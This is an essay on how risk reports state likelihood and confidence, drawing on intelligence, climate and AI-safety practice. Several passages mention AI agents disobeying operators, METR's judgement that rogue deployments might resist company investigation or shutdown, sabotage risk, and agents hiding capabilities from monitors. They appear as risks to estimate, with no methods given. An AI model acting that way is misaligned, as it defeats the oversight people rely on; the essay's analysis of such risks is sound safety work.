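In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, began printing percentages in some of its reports. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reconstructed the episode from declassified files and interviews. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had complained repeatedly about phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, so could his analysts. The analysts gave each judgment a percentage for how probable it was and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources.

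At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, which they found more useful in reports on current events than in longer-range estimates. Few liked the letters. In July the agency put percentages on every major judgment in its daily notices and dropped the letters.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Five in six readers didn't answer, and those who did probably cared more about the question. DIA also asked whether the numbers were useful, which doesn't show whether people understood them better than words or whether the forecasts were any good.

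The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably a couple of years longer. Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but thinks a major reason was that its patrons had left. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Demand was also weaker than the survey had suggested. None of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study mentioned the percentages as an example to follow. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, told Marchio that the percentages "did not always work well", partly because analysts had too little training and nobody consistently tracked whether their judgments came true.

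Mathis's second reason matters most for a recurring report. The great advantage of a percentage is that someone can score it later. DIA took on the difficulties of using numbers, including the quarrels over them, but did not score them.

### False precision and other objections

The most common objection to numbers is that they imply knowledge the writers don't have. Analysts in the DIA trial warned that percentages might make a "hunch" seem more precise than it was. The National Intelligence Council gave much the same reason in 2007 for sticking to words. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook trains many intelligence analysts, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction.

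Lowenthal's question has an empirical answer, at least for short-range forecasts. Rounding made the volunteers' forecasts slightly less accurate and the best volunteers' forecasts considerably less accurate, so the finer differences carried information. The objection is stronger against spurious digits than against numbers in general. Writers who fear that "10%" looks too exact can print "about 10%" or "5–15%". An analyst who picks "very unlikely" from ODNI's scale is still guessing that the chance lies between 5% and 20%, even if the report leaves out the numbers.

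Friedman's own tables support a better argument for bands, which is that rounding moderates the forecasts of people who are too sure of themselves. The team also scored the forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. Under that rule, ordinary participants' most extreme forecasts improved by a median of 7.5% when the team rounded them to seven equal bands, which changes a forecast of 0% to 7%. Writers with no scored record therefore have a reason to be wary of figures close to 0% or 100%, though they can still use numbers everywhere else.

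Numbers are also easy to misuse. A headline writer can quote "10%" without the threshold, the date or the government's role. "Very unlikely" can be quoted out of context too, and then its meaning is also unclear. The risk specific to numbers is that readers will do arithmetic with them. A reader might multiply the 10% by US$100 million and treat the result as the expected cost of disobedient agents. That would be wrong, because the judgment covers only losses that a government attributes in writing.

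Many analysts also don't want to use numbers. A CIA employee who took a course in statistical methods in the 1970s returned to find that the office had no interest in applying them to political analysis. People who resist numbers often assume that using them takes mathematical talent. Friedman's team checked this and found that, among forecasters of similar accuracy, those with more education or higher numeracy scores weren't noticeably better at making fine distinctions. But volunteers randomly assigned to about an hour of training on topics such as base rates and common biases could make finer distinctions than the rest. Almost any team that produces a report can spare an hour per writer for this.

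### What a series adds to the cost

In a series of reports, bands like those in Kent's chart can also hide the change that readers are looking for. On ODNI's scale, a risk that rises from 21% to 44% is "unlikely" in both editions, although it has more than doubled.

Fixed end dates make this worse. If the danger stays constant, the invented report's 10% falls to about 5% after a quiet first year, and both figures are "very unlikely". A 20% chance is also "very unlikely", but with only 12 months left it would mean that the danger had more than quadrupled. Readers who saw "very unlikely" in the first edition and again a year later therefore couldn't tell whether the danger was steady or had grown fourfold. Six months after that, with the danger still constant, the figure would drop to 2.6% and the wording to "almost no chance", only because less time remained.

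Writers can also change the word for a given probability by switching scales. If a report switched from ODNI's scale to the IPCC's, a 60% judgment would go from "likely" to "about as likely as not".

None of these problems arises if the number is on the page. The invented report's writers keep the word, because some readers are poets and will take in "very unlikely" more readily than a figure, and they put the figure next to it:

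> It is very unlikely (about 10%) that by 31 December 2028 a national government will attribute losses above US$100 million to an AI agent acting against its operator's instructions.

They use ODNI's scale, keep to its first row of terms and print the scale on the opening page of every edition. If the word and the number seem to conflict, the number takes precedence. Numbers also make small revisions visible, and a move from 10% to 11% may attract more attention than it deserves. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points removes most of these small changes.

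### Language models as readers and writers

Language models now draft and summarize reports, so a likelihood word may pass through one or more of them before a person reads it. In 2026, several teams published tests of how models handle such words.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a probability for each of eleven expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with an average of 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to give higher numbers, including for "unlikely" and "improbable". The gap was widest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. If a model uses "unlikely" in line with its own numbers, human readers will on average infer a lower probability than the model's estimate.

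The team also tested whether models could recover a number from the word they had chosen for it. They gave a model a number, asked for a word, and then in a fresh query asked the same model what number the word stood for. This resembles what happens when one model drafts a sentence from a table of figures and another later summarizes it for a dashboard. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, by 15. Four models had average errors above 25 points, the average error from always answering 50. Newer models may well do better, but even an error of 4.5 points is nearly half of a 10% risk.

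Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier study by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same likelihood phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but less. A model that summarizes a risk report might therefore make a risk the report calls "unlikely" sound more or less likely, depending on the model's own estimate.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine models turn numbers into words. They gave the models samples from simulated predictions about floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the aurora, and had them choose among the seven words of the IPCC's scale. The models usually chose the same word when a question was repeated. But the order of their words often didn't match the order of the probabilities. For example, a model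 might use "likely" for a lower probability than one it had called "unlikely" elsewhere. The team calls this miscalibration, though the test doesn't compare forecasts with events. Changing the subject matter alone could change the results. Giving the models the exact probability made them less sensitive to the subject but didn't fix their poor choice of words. Most of the models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, so the result is weaker evidence about the large models that a well-funded report would use.

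Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions and used them to convert models' hedges about their own answers to test questions into confidence figures. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, these figures helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance. The conversion worked better when the team derived a separate set of numbers for each model from its record of right and wrong answers. A writer who asks a model whether an attack is feasible and is told "very likely" can't assume that the phrase has its usual human meaning or the one ODNI gives it.

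The safest course is to state likelihoods in a form that models need to interpret as little as possible. A model that summarizes the invented report can copy "about 10%" directly, but it may replace "very unlikely" with a phrase of its own. Before publishing the summary, the writers can search it for the figure.

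## Rating very small chances of very large harm

The writers of the invented report can fit their 10% judgment onto ODNI's scale. They also want to rate something far worse and far less likely:

> By 31 December 2028 a national government will attribute more than 10,000 deaths to a single incident in which an AI agent acted against its operator's instructions.

A report's writers may think the chance of a very large harm is well under 1%, but ODNI's lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%. Climate scientists call anything under 1% "exceptionally unlikely", but that term covers both 0.9% and one in a billion. Anthropic and METR have often written "very low" without giving a range.

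The rating "very low" can cover probabilities that differ a hundredfold. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to one. Suppose a half-yearly report rates the risk of a catastrophe over the next six months as "very low" in twenty consecutive editions. If "very low" means 1% each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those ten years is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If it means 0.01%, the chance is about 0.2%.

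### METR's "plausibly" and "very low"

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* has the same problem. METR judged that AI agents could "plausibly" have started small rogue deployments but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this a "statement bounding risk" and explains that the second half means the agents could not have hidden a sizable rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

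This limits what the agents could do, but readers can't tell from it how likely METR thought it was to be wrong. The executive summary gives no probability for either half. Such wording doesn't separate 0.01% from 1%, which matters more because METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially" within months. If the chance of a robust one rose from 0.01% to 1%, METR could still use exactly the same words in the next edition.

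There is a decent case for rating these chances in words rather than numbers. METR drew on benchmarks, company information and a staff member's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Such evidence shows what agents can do and where safeguards are weak, but there is no obvious way to derive a rate of harm from it.

Still, METR has asked others for more precise figures. Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that this answer could mean anything from 0% to 50%. It suggested adding "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage. The same objection applies to "very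 unlikely", which could mean anything from 0% to 1%.

METR hasn't always distinguished "low" from "very low" either. In the summary of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR calls the catastrophic sabotage risk from two Claude models "low", but it later calls the risk from internal use of one of them "very low". Ten months later, Anthropic changed its own rating from "very low" to "low" and meant it as an increase.

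### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose the invented report's writers estimate a 1 in 10 chance that some agent makes a serious attempt at mass harm before the deadline. If one does, they estimate a 1 in 20 chance that safeguards fail to stop it. If the safeguards fail, they estimate a 1 in 500 chance that more than 10,000 people die and a government blames the agent by the deadline. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 100,000.

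Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the writers shouldn't print that figure as the risk. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument. The probability that readers care about is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% in that case, the first term is 0.00001 × 0.99, or 0.0000099, and the second is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The total is about 0.00011, or 1 in 9,100, which is eleven times the writers' figure. About nine-tenths of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

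Refining the argument hardly helps. If the writers found reasons to lower its result from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the total would only fall to about 1 in 10,000. The other two inputs matter far more:

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Total if the risk is then 0.1% | Total if the risk is then 1% | Total if the risk is then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
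| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 990 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 100 |

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. Journals had retracted only about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even these rates understate how often papers have serious flaws, because journals don't retract every flawed paper. Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1–2% of the time, despite having strong reasons to be careful.

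None of this measures how often a risk argument is wrong by enough to matter, and most arithmetic slips wouldn't turn 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 100. But 1% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a new argument about AI agents is wrong, because AI researchers have had much less time than doctors to learn where their arguments fail.

The risk if the argument is wrong is usually even harder to estimate. The catastrophe can still be unlikely, and the writers have to judge the risk from whatever else they know. In its review of the Anthropic survey, for example, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the model's months of public use supported that conclusion.

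Without this step, the formula can make anything look dangerous. Someone could assume a 1% chance that the safety case for toasters is wrong, and a 1% chance of mass death if it is, and get a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death from toasters. Decades of safe toaster use rule out the second assumption, but nobody has decades of experience with capable AI agents.

The problem is most extreme in physics. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Mangano may well have been right that the collider was safe, but nobody's reasoning about new physics is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

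Ord and colleagues answer the objection that an error could just as easily make an estimate too high as too low. That is true of estimates in general, but when an argument gives a probability of 1 in a billion, almost any other answer is higher. For the same reason, a judgment in the middle of the scale usually needs only a small correction. The invented report's 10% would rise only to 10.1% if its argument had a 1% chance of being wrong and the true figure in that case were 20%.

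The other objection is that every argument might be wrong, so the doubt never goes away. But it can shrink if a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are, and the total falls from 1 in 9,100 to about 1 in 91,000. Independent arguments are hard to find in AI. An argument that agents lack dangerous abilities and an argument that monitors would catch them may both depend on the assumption that agents aren't hiding what they can do. If half of each argument's 1% chance of error comes from a shared assumption, the total falls only to about 1 in 17,000.

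### Ways to print a very small chance

The simplest replacement for "very low" is the nearest power of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. That is probably as fine a distinction as anyone can draw, and readers can still see a tenfold change. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that similarly rates AI risks in bands and documents the assumptions behind each. But rounding can exaggerate small revisions near a boundary. A revision from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 3,000 would change the printed figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so writers should also give a range.

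Comparing the risk with a stated tolerance is more useful to someone who has to decide. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. If the invented report's readers had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for their catastrophe, the risk given by the writers' argument alone would be a tenth of the limit, but the total risk of 1 in 9,100 would be slightly over it. The comparison shows which figure the decision depends on. The limit has to come from somebody with the authority to set it, because a developer that picks its own can pick a convenient one. Writers should print the estimate next to the limit, because a risk can grow ninefold and still be reported as "within tolerance".

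A third option is to ask experts and print the spread of their answers. This works badly when the spread is very wide. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. The ordinary average is 12.6%, but the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 1.6%. An editor's choice between the two methods would determine the headline figure, so it is better to print both groups' answers.

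How a question is asked also affects the answers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. Anthropic's staff survey may have erred in the other direction. METR thought the survey's title and wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do, and Anthropic followed up with the five people whose first answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but following up only on the answers that imply more risk will tend to lower the results.

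### Chaining probabilities in a risk model

The invented report's three-step argument is a risk model, though a very small one. Engineers have built large ones since 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. As Jackson and colleagues describe, an event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backward from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers estimate a probability for each part and combine the estimates.

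Each probability has to take the earlier steps into account. The invented report's probabilities may not, although each looks reasonable by itself. Its 1 in 20, for example, might be based on how often safeguards fail against ordinary agents, and an agent that makes a serious attempt at mass harm may be more capable. If safeguards fail against it 1 time in 4, and it then kills more than 10,000 people 1 time in 100, the chain gives 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

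Jackson and colleagues also point out that these methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail. That is feasible for a reactor, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide its errors. An incomplete tree understates the risk because a missing branch adds nothing to the total.

One of the most detailed attempts so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine scenarios in which criminals and states use AI for cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success to get the expected damage per year. The team, led by SaferAI, first used threat reports and past cases to estimate these factors for attackers with little or no AI. It then asked how much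 each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks.

Small changes compound when factors are multiplied. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5^4). Errors compound too. If each factor could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of about nine when the errors are independent, and 81 when they all go the same way. Murray's team therefore asked experts for ranges and used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from those ranges thousands of times, to get a range for the total.

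In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the estimated risk. The models estimated a significantly higher risk still for an AI system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, over two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover more scenarios, the team also had language models simulate experts, and a human expert checked their figures for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. They also expressed less uncertainty and estimated a lower total risk. The seven-of-nine result may therefore understate AI's effect, although a comparison on one scenario is weak evidence.

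Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and they present the comparisons between and within scenarios as a proof of concept. That seems right. The writers of a recurring report could keep the model's structure fixed, enter new benchmark scores in each edition and report which factor changed. This would stop working once AI solved every task in the benchmarks, because the scores could not rise any further.

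Cyberattacks are also a favorable case for modeling. They happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, as Lohn notes, and the models estimate yearly damage from attacks that already occur. A model of a disobedient agent causing 10,000 deaths would have no such baseline.

### Are the numbers invented?

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against putting figures on such risks. If its two authors announced an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years, the essay suggests, readers would want to see the evidence before taking them seriously. But it argues that people tend to trust a number more than a word, even when the number is a guess, because people are used to probabilities that come from a sound method.

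Lohn's more technical objection is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In Lohn's example, a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. Going by the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But only one face in six definitely has a star, and as many as four might. Lohn calls 1/6 the "belief" in a star and 4/6 its "plausibility", and attributes the gap to ignorance. Most of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk is similarly missing. A forecaster who says 25% might have strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, or almost no evidence either way. Lohn recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and against it.

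These are good reasons to distrust a bare number, but "very low" is no better. A company that releases a model because the risk is "very low" has decided that the chance is below some level it can accept, even if nobody wrote that level down. The unwritten level is as much a guess as a printed figure, and outsiders can't dispute it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when engineers who warned of disaster had no large trials to draw on either. Risk managers routinely use imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgment, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. Murray's team adds that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

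The essay's warning about false authority still holds, and it is strongest for the rarest events, since no one will ever score a forecast of 1 in 10,000 from a single series. The invented report's writers can at least show where their figure came from. They print:

> The chance is roughly 1 in 10,000, and could reasonably be from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000. The argument below gives 1 in 100,000. Most of the 1 in 10,000 comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

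## Stating how solid the basis is and who disagrees

The invented report rates its main judgment "very unlikely (about 10%)", but its writers could give the same rating after studying a hundred past incidents or after discussing the question for an afternoon. Report writers usually show how solid the basis is with a confidence grade of low, moderate or high. US intelligence agencies have used such grades for more than two decades without agreeing on what they mean.

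### Grades without a shared definition

ODNI bases confidence in a judgment on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. It tells analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in their knowledge, and to explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions.

These grounds can support different levels of confidence. The invented report's writers know a lot about AI agents but little about how finance ministries assign blame. Their sources are accounts of a handful of public incidents, mostly from the developers involved. Their reasoning about official delays is fairly strong. A single grade has to combine all of this, and nobody can recover the separate judgments from it.

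ODNI also bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may think "high" describes the odds and conclude that an attack is close to impossible. Using two sentences avoids this and leaves room for a reason: "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because three independent sources agree."

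The directive gives a percentage range for every likelihood term but doesn't define the grades. A 2019 paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University, later released by ODNI (2024), found that most agencies had adopted the same three grades but disagreed on the criteria. All of them gave source quality the most weight. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. A judgment with excellent sources and one shaky assumption could therefore be "high" at one agency and "moderate" at another. The researchers also noticed an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most products.

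Grading confidence without defining the grades had already done damage. In an October 2002 estimate, US analysts wrote that they had "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, but they didn't explain the phrase. After the 2003 invasion, nobody found the weapons. Congress then required agencies to express their confidence properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007. Senior officials kept complaining that they couldn't follow the grades. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately in the most prominent products, and this rule became part of the directive in 2015. Agencies were still rewriting their guidance in December 2018.

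The university's researchers use an imaginary war to show that the two scales aren't independent. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and that confidence is moderate. But the researchers call it "nonsensical" to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and that confidence is low, because analysts with so little to go on shouldn't be almost certain.

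That is right for a prediction that a country will invade, but not always for a prediction that it won't. An analyst with no sources in Sylvania could still say that it will almost certainly not invade tomorrow, because countries very rarely invade each other. An agency that grades sources would give this judgment low confidence, while one that grades overall knowledge would give it high confidence. Most judgments in an AI risk report are also predictions that something rare won't happen soon, and they often rest more on the lack of past cases than on direct evidence about the systems.

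### Splitting confidence into parts

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, who also led the study on rounding forecasts, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser proposed dividing confidence into three parts. These are the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information, which is how far the estimate could move as more comes in.

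A reader can use each of these separately. Unreliable evidence is a reason to check the sources. If reasonable people disagree widely about the same evidence, a minister should expect allies or opponents to reach a different figure in good faith. Responsiveness matters most to someone who can put off a decision until the next edition.

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two experiments. In one, national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions, and each component affected their evaluations differently. In the other, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty made political forecasts and consistently told the components apart. So people can use the distinctions when someone explains them. The experiments don't show that this improves their decisions, or that readers of a long report would keep track of three ratings for each of forty judgments.

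Responsiveness, the least familiar component, is easier to understand with an example. Suppose two teams both estimate that a government formally blames the AI agent after 10% of serious incidents. Each describes its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for rates. Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and works roughly as if the team had already seen *a* findings of blame and *b* incidents without one. One team uses Beta(1, 9), equivalent to ten incidents, and the other uses Beta(10, 90), equivalent to a hundred. If *n* more incidents produce *s* findings of blame, Bayes' rule gives a new average of (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

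| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(10, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 10% | 10% |
| Range that holds 90% of the probability | 0.6–28% | 6–15% |
| Estimate after 2 findings in 10 new incidents | 15% | 10.9% |
| Estimate after no findings in 10 new incidents | 5% | 9.1% |

Suppose an insurer would rewrite its policies if the estimate rose above 12%. The chance that ten more incidents will push the estimate past that point is about 26% on the Beta(1, 9) team's figures and about 2% on the other team's. Although both teams printed "10%", the insurer has a good reason to wait for the next edition in the first case and almost none in the second.

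The invented report's writers are much closer to Beta(1, 9). They leave the likelihood sentence as it is and add a paragraph below it:

> We have low confidence in this estimate because few cases are public, and developers described most of them. Our six writers' estimates range from 4% to 25%. We would raise the estimate by at least 5 percentage points if a government made a first finding against an agent, even for a much smaller loss.

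The word "low" is for people who skim. The other three sentences cover reliability, range of opinion and responsiveness, and the next edition can update each of them without changing the grade.

### The origin of COVID-19

A confidence grade protects readers only if writers include it whenever they repeat the judgment. In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of US agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an animal. One agency judged, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Analysts at three others couldn't settle on either explanation.

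In February 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Department of Energy, previously undecided, now favored a lab leak as the origin of COVID-19, with low confidence. The headline called a lab leak the "most likely origin", and the confidence level appeared only in the article. Senator Tom Cotton, who had raised the possibility early in 2020, responded with a post about "being proven right", although the department had not proved anything. The agencies that leaned toward a natural origin had not changed their view, which they also held with low confidence.

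The CIA was undecided about the origin of COVID-19 until January 2025, when it said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. Officials said it had reexamined existing intelligence rather than found anything new. Someone who compared only the two positions would probably have assumed there was new evidence.

The case also shows why low confidence in a judgment doesn't reliably show how much the judgment will change. The evidence about the first infections is thin and agencies interpret it in opposite ways, so low confidence is fair. But the most useful records are in China and may never be released, so the estimate and the low confidence could both stay the same for years.

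ODNI's ban on joining likelihood and confidence in one sentence may even have a drawback here, because a journalist can quote the sentence on likelihood and leave out the one that grades confidence. Writers can reduce the damage by naming the weakness in the main sentence without using a grade. For example, "On thin evidence, the department now leans toward a laboratory origin" is harder to present as proof.

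### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The IPCC defines its grades more fully. Under the guidance that Mastrandrea's team wrote, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and rises as the evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases.

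The guidance limits what authors may claim on a weak basis. If scientists barely understand a process, authors should describe only the evidence and agreement, without assigning a confidence level. Authors should give an event's probability only if their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't state that confidence. Under that rule, the invented report's writers would have to delete their 10%. A rule this strict suits a panel that can wait for more research. In a report on AI, it would remove the numbers from most judgments that readers have to act on soon, so ODNI's practice of allowing a likelihood with low confidence is the better model for such reports.

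Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed authors in 2018 on how they use the grid. The team presented seven of the grid's nine combinations and asked authors to give a confidence level or decline. The table shows the share who declined.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 12% | 6% | 3% |
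| Medium agreement | not asked | 4% | 6% |
| Low agreement | 12% | not asked | 14% |

Authors were most reluctant to answer when the evidence was robust but scientists disagreed. Those who did answer gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement, possibly because the guidance explains how to judge evidence but has much less on agreement. One author told the team that evidence and agreement shouldn't be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

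That author has a good point. Limited evidence with high agreement and robust evidence with low agreement might both come out as "medium confidence", but they call for different work before the next edition. In the first case someone has to collect more data, and in the second someone has to find out why scientists read the same data differently. Agreement can also add little evidence, as when ten AI researchers all expect agents to keep improving because they have all seen the same benchmark chart.

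Kause's team also asked what probability range best fitted "likely" and "very unlikely" when each came with high or medium confidence. Medium confidence produced ranges about 3 percentage points wider than high confidence did and moved both ends toward 50%, so "likely" outcomes seemed less probable and "very unlikely" ones more probable. Half of the surveyed authors' ranges for "likely" fell inside the official 66–100% with high confidence, but only 18% did with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", 42% fell inside the official range with high confidence and 20% with medium.

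Even the people who write the reports treated the confidence grade as a correction to the likelihood, which risks counting the same doubt twice. The sample was self-selected and many respondents skipped questions, so the exact shares may be off, but ordinary readers are unlikely to do better. In a report on AI risks, a lower confidence grade will tend to make unlikely harms sound likelier than the writers think they are. Printing the number should help with this too, since "about 10%" leaves less room for adjustment than "very unlikely".

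Confidence grades may also drift toward the middle. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. The average confidence grade was close to medium in every part of the report, and 59% of the confidence grades in the summary for policymakers were low to medium. The team calls this tone remarkably conservative for a field that overwhelmingly agrees that humans are changing the climate. But the count alone can't show that the grades were too cautious, because scientists spend most of their pages on open questions, and medium confidence may be right for those.

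A more serious worry is that authors will leave out whatever they can't grade. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, gives the example of the 2007 report, whose authors said they hadn't assessed how fast the polar ice sheets could slide into the sea. A city building levees for the middle of the projected range needs to know about that kind of possibility. The later guidance encouraged authors to cover such extremes. Writers on AI face the same temptation to leave out catastrophes, because the evidence about them will probably stay limited until it is too late to be useful.

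### A range for each level of confidence

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill try to give the IPCC's two scales a clear mathematical relationship in *Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment*. They would attach a probability range to each confidence level, with wider ranges at higher levels because a wider range is a safer claim. Each range would contain all the narrower ones.

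The invented report's writers might say they have low confidence in 7–13%, medium confidence in 4–20% and high confidence in 1–40%. Readers then choose the range that suits the stakes. A company deciding whether to run a training course could use 7–13%. A regulator with a lot to lose from being wrong would plan for 40%, the upper end of the widest range.

Readers can also use the ranges to combine findings. If two findings each have a probability of at least 66% at medium confidence, the probability that both are true is at least 32% (0.66 + 0.66 − 1), also at medium confidence. If a report gives only a confidence level for each finding, readers have to guess the ranges to do this calculation.

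Kause's team thought its results contrasted with this idea, because authors gave wider and less accurate ranges for "medium confidence". But the team counted a range as accurate if it fell inside the IPCC's official band, which a wide range is less likely to do. The idea is about whether a range contains the true probability, which the survey didn't test.

The main drawback is the amount of work, since writers would have to print several ranges for every judgment and still decide what evidence counts as "medium". That may be worth the effort for the five or six judgments that matter most in an edition, but a sentence on the basis is enough for the rest.

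### Confidence in AI safety cases

AI developers face a version of this problem when they argue that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident people can be in such a claim, using an argument that a model cannot help cyberattackers.

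The team treats confidence as the probability that the argument adequately supports its claim. It compares a developer to a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident". The 95% describes the forecaster's method and record, not the weather.

High confidence in the cyberattack argument is hard to reach. The team took a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, the team needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Adding up the doubts instead gives nearly the same answer (7 × 0.7% = 4.9% total doubt). If a developer were 95% confident in each component, its confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%.

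Barrett's team doubts that developers can reach 99.3% for components that involve predictions, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. The calculation assumes that they are independent and that no second line of argument supports the same claim, so a better-built case could justify more confidence. Still, the calculation is a good reason to be wary of the phrase "high confidence" at the end of a long argument.

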